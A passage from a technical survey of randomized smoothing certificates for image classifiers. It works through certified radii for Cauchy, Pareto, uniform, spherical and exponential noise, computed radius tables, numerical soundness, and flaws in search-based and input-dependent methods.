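For noise of scale λ, we multiply the radius by λ. The equation has only one positive solution. The largest possible probability of the other classes is 1 − p_A at δ = 0 and changes continuously with δ, so no shorter shift can bring it to 1/2.

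For p_A = 0.9, the worst interval runs from 1.68 to 4.44. A shift of 2.11 raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.5, but raises the probability of the half-line above 3.08 from 0.1 to only 0.26. Certifying shifts up to 3.08 would be unsound, since a shift of 3 could give the other classes 67% of the votes.

### Cauchy noise in many coordinates

If every coordinate receives independent Cauchy noise, this radius covers only shifts along a coordinate axis. A shift spread over several coordinates can be worse than an axis shift of the same ℓ1 norm, which cannot happen with log-concave noise.

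Suppose p_A = 0.99, which gives an axis radius of 7.85, and the adversary shifts two coordinates by 3.5 each, for a total ℓ1 length of 7. Suppose also that the other classes occupy the square where both noise coordinates lie between 2.26 and 9.72. Each coordinate lies in this range with probability 0.1 before the shift and 0.73 after it, so the probability of the square rises from 0.01 to 0.54. The prediction changes even though the shift's ℓ1 length is less than 7.85.

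The differential method still gives a sound ℓ1 radius in any number of dimensions. The gain of a Cauchy noise value t is 2t/(1 + t²), which is largest at t = 1. The fastest-growing region of probability p is an interval around 1, and it grows at the rate sin(πp)/π. Integrating the reciprocal of this rate from 1 − p_A to 1/2 gives the radius

−log tan( π(1 − p_A)/2 ).

| p_A | Sound for the whole ℓ1 ball | Exact for one coordinate | Quantile formula (wrong) |
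|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 1.84 | 2.11 | 3.08 |
| 0.99 | 4.15 | 7.85 | 31.82 |

The true ℓ1 radius lies between the first two values in each row, since the ball includes the axis shifts. The three values nearly agree when p_A is just above 1/2, but they diverge quickly as p_A approaches 1. At the largest p_A that 100,000 samples can certify, they are about 9, 96 and 4,600.

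### Pareto noise

Yang and colleagues derive an ℓ1 radius for another heavy-tailed noise, the symmetric Pareto distribution. The coordinates are independent and have density

q₁(t) = (a/(2λ)) (1 + |t|/λ)^(−1−a).

The density peaks sharply at zero, as for Laplace noise, but its tails follow a power law. A smaller a makes them heavier, and the variance is finite only for a above 2. On each side of zero, the logarithm of the density is convex, the opposite of what the quantile theorem requires. (The logarithm of the Cauchy density is concave between −1 and 1 and convex outside that range.)

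For Pareto noise, the gain is largest just above zero and then declines. The region that grows fastest is therefore an interval from 0 to some c, and it grows at the rate q₁(0) − q₁(c). Written as a function of the region's probability p, this rate is

(a/(2λ)) ( 1 − (1 − 2p)^(1+1/a) ).

The differential method then certifies an ℓ1 radius of

R = (λ/a) ∫ dy/(1 − y^(1+1/a)), from y = 0 to y = 2p_A − 1.

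Yang and colleagues write the integral as a hypergeometric function, which standard software can evaluate. When a = 1, the noise has tails that fall as slowly as those of Cauchy noise, and the integral simplifies to (λ/2) log(p_A/(1 − p_A)). This is 1.10λ when p_A = 0.9.

The radius is sound but need not be tight. A region's probability grows at the highest rate only while the region begins exactly at the input's position, and a fixed region cannot stay there as the input moves. For a = 1, repeating the Cauchy argument gives the exact radius along an axis, λ(√(p_A/(1 − p_A)) − 1), which is 2λ when p_A = 0.9. The worst region then runs from 1.5λ to 4λ, and a shift of 2λ raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.5. The true ℓ1 radius in many dimensions therefore lies between 1.10λ and 2λ, while the quantile formula would give 4λ.

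As a grows with λ/a fixed, Pareto noise approaches Laplace noise of scale λ/a, and the certified radius approaches the tight Laplace radius. Yang and colleagues searched over values of a on CIFAR-10, but Pareto noise did not match the certified accuracy of uniform noise.

### Splitting the pixel range instead of adding noise

The ℓ1 radius for uniform noise has a counterpart that needs no random sampling. Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*, replace the added noise with a random coarsening of the image. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1. For each pixel value xᵢ, the method draws a split point sᵢ uniformly between 0 and 2λ, where λ is at least 1/2. If sᵢ is below 1, it cuts the pixel range into two intervals, and the base classifier receives the midpoint of the interval that contains xᵢ. If sᵢ is 1 or more, there is no cut and the base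 classifier receives 1/2, which carries no information about the pixel. (For smaller λ, the method cuts the range into more than two intervals.)

Changing a pixel by δᵢ changes its midpoint only if the split point falls between the old and new values, which happens with probability |δᵢ|/(2λ). The probability that at least one midpoint changes is at most the sum of these probabilities, ‖δ‖₁/(2λ). If no midpoint changes, the base classifier receives the same image and returns the same class. A shift δ therefore changes the smoothed probability of any class by at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ), the same bound as for uniform noise, and the two-class radius is again λ(p_A − p_B).

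The probabilities can be added this way even if the split points depend on one another, so a single random number can determine all of them, for example by adding a fixed offset for each pixel and wrapping around at 2λ. Additive noise doesn't allow this. If every pixel received the same uniform number, all noisy copies of an image would lie on one line. Changing a single pixel would move them to a parallel line that doesn't overlap the first, so the certificate would guarantee no robustness.

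Ordinary image files have 256 brightness levels, so the split point's effect depends only on which two levels it falls between. One random number then has 2λ × 255 distinct outcomes, and the method runs the base classifier on all of them. With λ = 1 this takes 510 runs, compared with the usual 100,000 samples. The resulting class probabilities are exact, so the certificate has no failure probability. They include the runner-up's probability, so the method can certify predictions with p_A below 1/2.

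For example, suppose an image format has five brightness levels (0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1) and 2λ = 5/4, so the possible split points are 1/8, 3/8, 5/8, 7/8 and 9/8. A pixel of value 1/4 with split point 7/8 becomes 7/16, the midpoint between 0 and 7/8. If the top class wins four of the five runs and a rival wins one, the certified radius is 0.625 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.375. Changing one pixel by one level, an ℓ1 distance of 0.25, affects only one run, so the top class still wins by at least three to two. A change of two levels can affect two runs and reverse the result.

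The guarantee covers only altered images that use the same brightness levels. This restriction is mild, because an attacker must use those levels anyway to save the result as an ordinary image file. Levine and Feizi report substantially larger ℓ1 certificates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet than Yang and colleagues did. They attribute the gain partly to the exact probabilities and partly to the base classifier performing better on the coarsened images.

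### Using the limits on pixel values

The limit on pixel values that Voracek and Hein use also enlarges the ℓ1 radius for uniform noise, without changing the classifier or the noise. With λ = 5 and p_A = 0.9, the ordinary radius is 4. The shift that limits this radius changes one pixel by 4, which is impossible in a valid image.

The worst valid shift of a given length changes as many pixels as possible by 1, the maximum, and one more pixel by the remainder. Each change of 1 multiplies the overlap by 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. After four such changes, the overlap is 0.656, and a fifth pixel must change by 0.86 to reduce it to the critical value of 0.6. The radius for valid images is therefore 4.86 instead of 4. If p_A = 1, the radius is 6.59, which exceeds the usual limit of λ = 5.

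The radius also depends on the image. A mid-grey pixel can change by at most 0.5 in either direction, so in an entirely mid-grey image the adversary has to spread the change over more pixels, and the radius at p_A = 0.9 rises to 4.98.

This gain relies on the product formula for the overlap, which requires independent noise in each coordinate. The gain does not carry over to Levine and Feizi's method when one random number determines all the split points. An adversary can then choose pixels that respond to different values of that number, so their effects add up in full.

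## Noise that depends only on distance: radii from a computed table

Spherical noise has a density that depends only on ‖z‖₂, the noise vector's distance from the origin. Gaussian noise is the best-known example. Others are exponential noise, with density proportional to exp(−‖z‖₂/λ), power-law noise, with density proportional to (1 + ‖z‖₂²)^(−a) for some a > d/2, and uniform noise on a ball. Except in the Gaussian case, the coordinates depend on one another, so the quantile theorem does not apply, and the exact ℓ2 radius usually has no formula. But spherical symmetry reduces the worst case to integrals over a single variable, which a computer can evaluate in advance, storing the resulting radii in a table.

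### How the density shapes the worst case

The noise has density q̄(‖z‖₂), where q̄ is a decreasing function. The likelihood ratio is then q̄(‖z − δ‖₂)/q̄(‖z‖₂), which depends only on the distances from z to the origin and to δ.

| Density proportional to | The likelihood ratio depends on | Ratio level sets |
|---|---|---|
| exp(−‖z‖₂²/(2σ²)) | the component of z along δ | planes |
| exp(−‖z‖₂/λ) | ‖z‖₂ − ‖z − δ‖₂ | sheets of hyperboloids |
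| (1 + ‖z‖₂²)^(−a) | (1 + ‖z‖₂²)/(1 + ‖z − δ‖₂²) | spheres |
| a constant on a ball | which of the two balls contain z | three solid regions |

For exponential noise, the distance to the origin minus the distance to δ is constant on each ratio level set, so each level set is one sheet of a hyperboloid with foci at the origin and δ. The worst-case classifier gives the rival classes the region inside a sheet that curves around δ.

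For power-law noise, let r be the length of the shift δ and let c = κ^(1/a) for a threshold κ > 1. The noise values with a likelihood ratio of at least κ fill a ball with centre cδ/(c − 1) and radius √(cr²/(c − 1)² − 1). The region is bounded, as it is for Cauchy noise, the case d = 1 and a = 1.

In two dimensions with a = 2, this worst case has an exact solution. Stereographic projection, the map that flattens a globe from one pole, turns the noise into a uniform distribution on a sphere and turns discs into caps. Comparing the caps gives the radius

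R = √( 1/√(p_A(1 − p_A)) − 2 ).

For p_A = 0.9, the certified radius is 1.15. The worst region is a disc of radius 2 whose centre lies 2.89 from the origin, and the shift raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.5.

### Slicing space by density

Most spherical noises have no such shortcut, and integrating directly over a curved region in thousands of dimensions is hopeless. The level set method of Yang and colleagues slices the space into density level sets instead. The layer of noise values with density between t and t + dt has thickness dt/‖∇q‖₂, so a region U has probability

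P(U) = ∫ t ( ∫ 1/‖∇q(z)‖₂ dz ) dt,

where the inner integral runs over the part of the level set q = t that lies in U. This helps only if that part has a simple shape. For spherical noise each density level set is a sphere, the gradient has the same length everywhere on it, and the worst-case region cuts out a cap. We need only the cap's share of the sphere's surface.

Let B(x; m) be the distribution function of the Beta distribution with both parameters equal to m. If we pick a point uniformly from a sphere of radius s in d dimensions, its component along a given direction is at least cs with probability B((1 − c)/2; (d − 1)/2). In three dimensions this is (1 − c)/2, because a cap's area is proportional to its height, as Archimedes showed.

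Now take a shift of length r and a threshold κ, and let the rival classes occupy all noise values with a ratio of at least κ. A noise value at distance s from the origin belongs to this region if its distance from δ is at most t, where q̄(t) = κq̄(s). The points on the sphere that satisfy this form a cap facing δ, with share

B( (t² − (s − r)²)/(4rs); (d − 1)/2 ).

Averaging this share over the noise length s, whose density is proportional to s^(d−1) q̄(s), gives the region's probability before the shift.

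For the probability after the shift, we draw the spheres around δ instead. A point at distance s from δ belongs to the region if its distance from the origin is at least t′, where q̄(t′) = q̄(s)/κ. The share is now

B( ((s + r)² − t′²)/(4rs); (d − 1)/2 ),

and we average it over the same distribution of s. In both formulas the share is 0 if the first argument is negative and 1 if it exceeds 1. If κq̄(s) is larger than the density at the origin, no t exists and the first share is 0.

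For the main families, the noise length s = ‖z‖₂ has a standard distribution. If the density is proportional to ‖z‖₂^(−j) exp(−‖z‖₂^k), then s^k has a Gamma distribution with parameter (d − j)/k. If it is proportional to (1 + ‖z‖₂^k)^(−a), then s^k has a beta prime distribution. The noise can therefore be generated by drawing a length and multiplying it by a random direction.

### Building the table

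Finding the radius from a given p_A takes two nested searches. The outer search varies the length of the shift, and for each length an inner search finds the threshold (Shu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024, *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*). Starting from the radius instead removes one of the searches. Yang and colleagues' algorithm does this for a list of radii r₁ < r₂ < … as follows.

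1. For each radius r, find by binary search the threshold κ at which the worst-case region has probability 1/2 after a shift of length r.
2. Compute the region's probability before the shift, p, and store 1 − p next to r. This is the smallest p_A that rules out a change of prediction at that distance.
3. To certify an input, estimate p_A as usual and return the largest r in the table whose stored value is below it.

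The search in the first step is easy because raising κ always shrinks the region.

Two facts justify testing one shift per radius. Rotating the space does not change the noise, so all shifts of the same ℓ2 length have the same worst case. We also need to know that shorter shifts are never worse, which failed for the uniform noise with gaps. Zhang and colleagues prove it for densities proportional to ‖z‖₂^(−k) exp(−‖z‖₂²/(2σ²)), and a slicing argument covers every spherical density that decreases with distance. Their formula for the worst case, already used for Laplace noise, can be rewritten as

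L(p_A, δ) = max over κ ≥ 0 of [ ∫ min(κq(z), q(z − δ)) dz − κ(1 − p_A) ].

The integral is the volume under the lower of two hills, one centred at the origin and the other at δ. Each horizontal slice is the overlap of two balls. As the centres move apart, every overlap shrinks or stays the same, so L never increases as the shift gets longer.

Since L does not depend on the input or the base classifier, one table works for every image and every network, as long as the dimension and the shape of the density stay the same. Changing the scale λ only rescales the radii. The table also gives ℓ1 and ℓ∞ radii. The ℓ1 ball of radius R lies inside the ℓ2 ball of the same radius and touches it on the axes, so the ℓ1 radius is the same. The corners of the ℓ∞ ball are √d times as far away as its faces, so the ℓ∞ radius is R/√d.

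*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) extends computed radii to noise with a different scale σᵢ in each coordinate. Dividing every coordinate by its scale recovers the original problem, so the guarantee holds for every shift with ‖(δ₁/σ₁, …, δ_d/σ_d)‖₂ < R. These shifts fill an ellipsoid, and the largest ℓ2 ball inside it has radius R times the smallest σᵢ.

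In 2026, Zargarbashi and colleagues still referred readers to Yang and colleagues' methods for noises other than Gaussian.

### A table for exponential noise in three dimensions

Three dimensions are convenient for a worked example, because the cap shares are linear and we can do both integrals by hand. Let λ = 1 and write g = log κ. The rival classes occupy the noise values that are closer to δ than to the origin by at least g. Since t = s − g and t′ = s + g, the integrals give

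before the shift: (r − g)(r + g + 4)/(8r) · e^(−(r+g)/2)

after the shift: 1 − (r + g)(r − g + 4)/(8r) · e^(−(r−g)/2)

For r = 2, the second expression equals 1/2 at g = 0.80, so κ = 2.23. The hyperboloid then crosses the axis at a distance of 1.40 from the origin, so shorter noise vectors never fall in the region. The region covers 16% of the sphere of radius 3 around the original input and 44% of the sphere of the same radius around the shifted input. Averaged over all lengths, the region's probability rises from 0.1255 to 0.5, so the table entry for r = 2 is p_A = 0.8745.

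| Radius r | Threshold κ | Required p_A, rounded up | Radius from the differential method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.7287 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 2.23 | 0.8745 | 1.94 |
| 3 | 4.70 | 0.9469 | 2.88 |
| 4 | 10.87 | 0.9786 | 3.82 |

An input with p_A = 0.9 gets a radius of 2 from this coarse table. The exact radius is 2.27, which a table with steps of 0.01 would return. Interpolating between rows is unsafe. The required p_A rises more and more slowly as the radius grows, so a straight line between two rows overestimates the radius. At p_A = 0.9, the line between the second and third rows gives 2.35.

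### Formulas for exponential noise and the uniform ball

The last column of the table comes from a formula. For exponential noise the gain of a noise value, the rate at which its log-likelihood ratio begins to grow, is the cosine of its angle to the shift, divided by λ. Yang and colleagues apply the differential method to these gains and obtain the ℓ2 radius

R = λ(d − 1) artanh( 1 − 2B⁻¹(1 − p_A; (d − 1)/2) ),

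where B⁻¹ is the inverse of the Beta distribution function and artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. In three dimensions this simplifies to λ log(p_A/(1 − p_A)). In two it becomes −λ log tan(π(1 − p_A)/2), which is also the sound ℓ1 radius for independent Cauchy coordinates. The two noises look nothing alike, but their gains have the same distribution, that of the cosine of a uniformly random angle, and the differential method uses nothing else.

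The formula never overstates the radius, but it can understate it. In three dimensions with p_A = 0.9, it gives 2.20 instead of 2.27, which is about 3% too low. In two dimensions with p_A about 0.907, it gives 1.92, while the exact radius is 2. Yang and colleagues found in their comparison that this gap disappears in high dimensions.

The reason is the shape of the fastest-growing region. For a tiny shift, the noise values with the highest gains fill a cone whose tip is at the input. As with Pareto noise, a fixed region cannot keep this position relative to the input as the input moves. In high dimensions, however, hardly any noise lands near the tip. Where the noise does land, the cone is almost indistinguishable from a half-space, so one fixed half-space can grow at nearly the highest rate as the input moves. The formula can therefore replace the table for images. Yang and colleagues use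 the table for the power law and for exponential-type densities with other exponents, for which they give no such formula.

To compare these radii with the Gaussian ones, we need the noise variance, which is σ² = (d + 1)λ² for exponential noise. At p_A = 0.9, the exact radius is 1.14σ in three dimensions. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the formula gives 1.281σ, while Gaussian noise gives 1.282σ.

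Uniform noise on a ball of radius λ needs neither method. As with the cube, only the overlap matters, and the overlap of two balls consists of two equal caps, solid ones this time. The radius follows from the volume of a cap:

R = λ( 2 − 4B⁻¹(3/4 − p_A/2; (d + 1)/2) ).

This certified radius is exact in every dimension, and for d = 1 it reduces to 2λ(p_A − 1/2), the earlier result for an interval. The noise has variance σ² = λ²/(d + 2), and in high dimensions the certified radius approaches 2σΦ⁻¹(1/4 + p_A/2), which is 1.05σ at p_A = 0.9 and only 1.35σ at p_A = 1. Almost all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies just inside its surface, so even a small shift moves much of the noise outside the original ball.

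### Gaussian-type noise with other exponents

Shu and colleagues examined densities proportional to exp(−½(‖z‖₂/λ)^η), which include exponential noise (η = 1) and Gaussian noise (η = 2). They chose λ so that every exponent gives the same variance σ². One might expect the exponent to matter, since it controls how quickly the tails fall. But when d is much larger than η, Shu and colleagues find that the p_A required for a radius r is approximately

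p_A = B( 1/2 + r/(2σ√d); (d − 1)/2 ),

and η has dropped out. The expression has a simple geometric meaning. In high dimensions almost all of the noise lies close to a sphere of radius σ√d, and the formula gives the share of that sphere on the near side of a plane at distance r. As d grows, this share approaches Φ(r/σ), the Gaussian result. The largest difference between the two is 0.0014 in 100 dimensions and 0.000014 in 10,000.

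Their experimental results are consistent with this. For exponents 1, 2, 4 and 8, certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 was between 21.5% and 21.6% on CIFAR-10 and between 37.9% and 38.0% on ImageNet. These certificates also used the top-class probability under a second noise distribution, but Shu and colleagues report that the exponent has a similar effect without it.

The result depends on η being small compared with d. If η grows while d stays fixed, the density flattens inside a sphere and drops to zero outside it, so the noise approaches the uniform distribution on a ball. The certified radius for that distribution is much smaller when p_A is high.

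The exponent also matters if we multiply the density by ‖z‖₂^(−2k) with 2k close to d. The extra factor spreads the noise over a wide range of lengths, so the argument from a single sphere no longer applies. With this density, certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1.0 rose from 20.1% with η = 0.25 to 36.8% with η = 8, which is still below the Gaussian figure.

### Keeping the computed radius sound

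Unlike a formula, a computed table can contain numerical errors even when the proof behind it is correct. One such error, specific to high dimensions, is underflow. For Gaussian noise with σ = 1 in 3,072 dimensions, the density at a typical noise value is about 10^(−1893), but double-precision arithmetic rounds anything below about 10^(−324) to zero. Working with logarithms throughout avoids this problem. The distance t in the cap formula then solves log q̄(t) = log q̄(s) + log κ, which involves only numbers of moderate size.

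The integral over the noise length also causes trouble. In the same example, the length averages 55.4 with a standard deviation of only 0.7, so a general-purpose routine that integrates from zero to infinity may handle the narrow peak badly. Shu and colleagues found that the SciPy library loses precision when the Gamma parameter exceeds about 500, which for Gaussian noise means more than 1,000 dimensions. They instead integrated over a central range divided into 256 equal segments.

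They chose this range because a simple inequality shows that it omits at most 0.0001 of the probability. The true omission is far smaller, but a strict proof based on that bound alone would have to allow for the full 0.0001. That is more than 1 − p_A when 100,000 samples all agree, which is only 0.00007, so certificates near the sampling ceiling need a tighter error bound.

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* describes a stricter procedure that requires an absolute integration error of at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ and abstains if the integration routine cannot reach it, which never happened in the experiments. The procedure then adds or subtracts this error, whichever weakens the certificate, and uses the conservative endpoint of each binary search.

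The same precautions work for a table. Every κ gives a true point on the growth function, so an imprecise search for κ makes the radius smaller than necessary but still sound, provided the region's probability after the shift is certainly below 1/2. To ensure this, we keep the upper end of the search interval for κ and check that the computed probability after the shift plus the integration error is below 1/2. We then subtract that error from the probability before the shift and round the stored p_A up.

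Random sampling can replace the integration. Zhang and colleagues draw n noise values and average max(0, κ − q(z − δ)/q(z)), which estimates the integral in their bound. With failure probability α, the error is at most κ√(log(2/α)/(2n)). For α = 0.001 and 100,000 samples, this is 0.006κ. But for Gaussian noise at p_A = 0.99, κ is about 15 at the certified radius, so the error bound is 0.09, and lowering it to 0.001 would take about 850 million samples. Sampling is more useful for densities that mix two norms, such as ‖z‖∞^(−k) exp(−‖z‖₂²/(2σ²)), whose level sets are not spheres. Zhang and colleagues propose this density against ℓ∞ shifts.

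Floating-point arithmetic introduces a further error for every noise in use, including those with exact formulas. The proofs assume noise drawn from a continuous density, but a computer draws from a finite set of floating-point numbers and rounds again when it adds the noise to the input. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) argues that one cannot trace these errors for normal noise. Its method rounds the input to a fixed grid and builds the noise from random integers with exact arithmetic. In its experiments, the sound and unsound versions performed essentially the same. Sampling the noise once for a whole dataset and reusing it made the extra sampling time negligible.

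## Noise with no formula: convolution, sampling and search

Most pairings of noise and norm have no formula for the certified radius and too little symmetry to reduce the worst case to a single integral. A computer can still solve the worst case for a given shift. Extending the result to a whole ball is harder because a program can test only finitely many directions.

### Adding up log-ratios

For any noise with independent coordinates that share a density q₁, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is a sum of d independent terms, as it was for Laplace noise:

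S = Σ log( q₁(zᵢ − δᵢ)/q₁(zᵢ) ).

To find the distribution of S for a fixed shift δ, a program can tabulate the distribution of each term and combine the tables by convolution, which gives the distribution of a sum of independent random numbers. The fast Fourier transform (FFT) makes this quick even for tables with a million entries. If every coordinate shifts by the same amount, all the terms have the same distribution, and repeated doubling avoids most of the convolutions. The 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image then need only twelve, two to add three terms and ten to double the number of terms repeatedly.

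In terms of S, the formula of Zhang and colleagues for the worst case becomes

L(p_A, δ) = max over κ ≥ 0 of [ 1 − κ(1 − p_A) − E max(0, 1 − κe^(−S)) ],

where E is the average over noise values at the shifted input.

### Laplace noise against an ℓ∞ shift

With Laplace noise of scale λ and an adversary who raises every coordinate by r, each term of S equals −r/λ when the noise is below 0 and r/λ when it is above r, as in the one-coordinate case. When r is much smaller than λ, hardly any coordinates have noise between 0 and r, so S is nearly (r/λ)(n₊ − n₋), where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative noise entries.

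Each term has variance of about (r/λ)². Its mean is about −(r/λ)²/2 at the original input and +(r/λ)²/2 at the shifted one. By the central limit theorem, S is approximately normal at both inputs, with the same means and variance as the log-ratio for Gaussian noise when ‖δ‖₂/σ = √d·r/λ. The Gaussian result therefore carries over:

R ≈ λΦ⁻¹(p_A)/√d.

For a CIFAR-10 image with p_A = 0.9, this is 0.023λ, or about three brightness steps if λ = 0.5. We can check this by counting the positive noise entries. On average, 1,536 of the 3,072 entries are positive, and the count exceeds 1,571 about 10% of the time. Suppose the classifier returns a rival class exactly when the count exceeds 1,571. Shifting every entry by 0.023λ makes each slightly more likely to be positive and raises the average count to about 1,571, so the rivals' probability rises from 0.1 to about one half.

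About 35 of the 3,072 entries fall between 0 and r. Including their exact contribution makes the radius about 0.4% larger. The approximation is much rougher for a few coordinates, as these radii for λ = 1 and p_A = 0.9 show.

| Coordinates | Radius from the full log-ratio | λΦ⁻¹(p_A)/√d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.61 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 3,072 | 0.0232 | 0.0231 |

The corner we tested is a worst-case shift in the ℓ∞ ball if each coordinate's noise density is symmetric and falls away from its peak. For a single coordinate, the slicing argument for spherical noise shows that a longer shift never raises L, whatever the value of p_A. By a theorem of David Blackwell, some random transformation then turns the two noise distributions for the longer shift into the two for the shorter one. A base classifier could apply this transformation to that coordinate before classifying, so any failure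 possible under the shorter shift is also possible under the longer one. Repeating the argument for each coordinate extends any shift in the ball to a corner that is at least as bad, and all corners are equivalent by symmetry.

The calculation along the corner therefore gives the tight ℓ∞ radius for any noise with independent coordinates and a symmetric, single-peaked density, including Cauchy noise. By the same argument, lengthening a shift in any fixed direction never makes it easier to certify under such noise.

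### Borrowing from privacy accounting

Researchers in differential privacy call the log-ratio S the privacy loss and routinely compute its distribution with FFTs. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* applies this method to smoothing. Its adversary can add or remove training examples and alter the test image. The defence adds noise in every training step and to the test image, so S has one term for each training step and one for the test image. The calculation replaces each step with a simple pair of distributions that are at least as easy to tell apart, then convolves the resulting log-ratio distributions using Google's differential privacy library. Treating each colour value in an image as a step gives the calculation for Laplace noise. The number of terms is similar on CIFAR-10, where eight passes through the training data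 take about 3,100 steps and an image has roughly as many colour values.

The tables store S only on a grid, so the program has to round. Rounding every term up can only increase the average in the formula for L, which makes the certificate weaker but keeps it sound. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024) proves the general principle that any valid lower bound on the trade-off function, even a pessimistic one, certifies the smoothed classifier.

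For Laplace noise, we can choose a grid that contains −r/λ and r/λ, so only the 35 or so entries between them need rounding. With a grid spacing of r/(100λ), the sum has about 614,000 possible values, and rounding up reduces the radius by only about 0.2%. Other noises need finer grids or better rounding. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (Feldman and Shenfeld, 2026) uses a rounding rule that preserves the mean, which reduces the error in the average privacy loss from the order of the accuracy parameter to roughly the order of its square.

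### Sampling the ratio and searching for the worst shift

Convolution requires independent coordinates and handles one shift at a time. *UniCR* aims more broadly to find the radius for any continuous noise density and any ℓp norm with p > 0, without a separate analysis for each case. When the certificate uses only p_A, the method works as follows.

1. Draw noise values and compute the likelihood ratio of each one for a candidate shift. Sort the ratios and take as the threshold t the value that a share p_A of them do not exceed.
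2. Compute the ratio for noise values at the shifted input. The share with a ratio of at most t is an estimate of L.
3. If the estimate is above 1/2, lengthen the shift, and if it is below, shorten it. Continue by binary search until the estimate is close to 1/2.
4. Repeat this for other directions and return the length of the shortest shift found.

Particle swarm optimization chooses the directions. It keeps a set of candidate shifts, called particles, and repeatedly moves each one towards the best positions that it and the others have found. The particles start with all coordinates equal for ℓ∞ shifts and with a single nonzero coordinate for other norms.

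The computed radii closely match the known curves for Gaussian noise against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ shifts and for Laplace noise against ℓ1 shifts. Certification takes less than 10 seconds per image on average, even for ImageNet. If the noise is fixed, a user could compute the curve once and reuse it for every image, as with the table for spherical noise.

The method can also indicate that a published radius is not tight. It gave much larger radii than the differential-privacy proof of Lecuyer and colleagues, and somewhat larger ones than the Pareto bound of Yang and colleagues. A larger numerical radius does not prove that the published one is loose, since the search may have missed the worst shift, but both of these bounds are loose.

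### Where the computed radius can be too large

The search tests only some directions, so even with exact arithmetic its result is an upper bound on the radius, but a certificate needs a lower bound.

For Laplace noise against ℓ2 shifts with p_A = 0.9, a shift along one axis, where the particles start, reaches the limit at 1.61λ. A shift spread evenly over the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image reaches it at an ℓ2 length of about 1.29λ, so a search that stayed near its starting point would overstate the radius by at least 25%. At p_A = 0.6 the axis shift reaches the limit first, at 0.22λ compared with 0.25λ for the even shift, so no single starting direction is right for every p_A. *UniCR* reports that it could not find a radius for Laplace noise against ℓ2 or ℓ∞ shifts when p_A was low, although convolution gives the ℓ∞ radius for every p_A above 1/2.

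The agreement with known curves is weak evidence that the search finds the worst direction. For Gaussian noise against ℓ2 shifts, all directions are equally bad. For Gaussian noise against ℓ∞ shifts and Laplace noise against ℓ1 shifts, the particles already start in the worst direction. These comparisons test the sampling and the binary search, but the curves would agree even if the swarm never improved on its starting directions. A harder test would use two-coordinate Cauchy noise with p_A = 0.99, where certification fails at an ℓ1 length of 7.85 for a shift along one axis, but already fails at 7 for a shift split evenly between the coordinates.

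The binary search assumes that longer shifts are worse. This holds when the noise has independent coordinates with a symmetric, single-peaked density, as all the noises listed in *UniCR* do. It fails for the earlier example of noise spread over separate intervals. The radius there was 0.4, but a search that began with a shift of 2 would converge to about 2.33.

Ties cause a separate problem in the first two steps. The method assigns the top class every noise value with a ratio of at most t, even if this brings the class's probability above p_A. For example, suppose the noise is uniform on [−1, 1] and p_A = 0.9. For any shift δ below 1.8, the threshold is 1, which is the ratio wherever the original and shifted densities overlap. The method then estimates L as 1 − δ/2 and stops at δ = 1, but the correct radius is 0.8. The theorem behind the method requires a threshold that gives exactly probability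 p_A, and no such threshold exists here. A continuous density with a flat top and steep sides gives almost the same wrong answer, so excluding densities with jumps would not solve the problem.

Sampling also introduces error, which the analysis bounds with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. This inequality limits the chance that an estimated distribution function is off by more than a given amount anywhere. The analysis sets that amount to 0.1. A few hundred samples make a larger error very unlikely, but an error just under 0.1 can still greatly inflate the computed radius. For Gaussian noise with p_A = 0.8, it could put the threshold at the 0.9 quantile, and a shifted probability of 0.4 could be estimated as 0.5. The computed radius would then be 1.53σ instead of 0.84σ. At p_A = 0.9, the allowed error puts no upper limit on the threshold.

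Typical errors are far smaller, between 0.01 and 0.02 with the 1,000 samples used for ImageNet, which is why the curves match so well. The swarm also keeps the shortest of many noisy estimates, which biases the result towards smaller, safer radii. However, the published algorithm subtracts no margin for error. Near the highest p_A that 1,000 samples can certify, its threshold depends on the seven largest ratios in the sample.

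### Noise chosen separately for each input

*UniCR* gets its best accuracy figures by tuning the noise for each image. A hill-climbing routine adjusts the shape and scale of the density in small steps and keeps each change that enlarges the radius. On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy from 38.6% to 48.4% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and from 17.4% to 26.8% at 1.0. On ImageNet, it rose from 58.8% to 62.6% at radius 0.5. The gain was largest for a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, where certified accuracy at radius 0.1 rose from 10.4% to 46.0%.

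The proof does not cover this procedure because it compares q(z) with q(z − δ), which are the same noise density centred at two inputs. If the system tunes its noise again for the altered image, it may choose a different density, and the certificate then applies to a different classifier from the one in use. The system cannot reuse the noise it would have chosen for the original image, because it receives only the altered one.

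Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) concluded that earlier certificates for smoothing with input-dependent noise lacked formal guarantees. They worked out the correct worst case for Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is σ₀ at the original input and σ₁ at the altered one. When σ₁ is smaller than σ₀, the worst region for the rival classes is a ball instead of a half-space. In high dimensions, even a slight difference between σ₀ and σ₁ can rule out certification. For CIFAR-10 with p_A = 0.99, no shift, however small, can be certified if σ₁ is below 0.961σ₀. For ImageNet the limit is 0.995σ₀.

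The reason is that high-dimensional noise has a nearly constant length. For CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the length is about 27.7, give or take 0.35. A base classifier that returns the top class only for noisy images more than 26.9 away from the original therefore has a top-class probability of 0.99. If σ falls to 0.48, the typical length falls to 26.6 and the probability to 0.19, even though the image has not changed. An adversary would need only a tiny alteration that makes the tuning routine choose the smaller σ.

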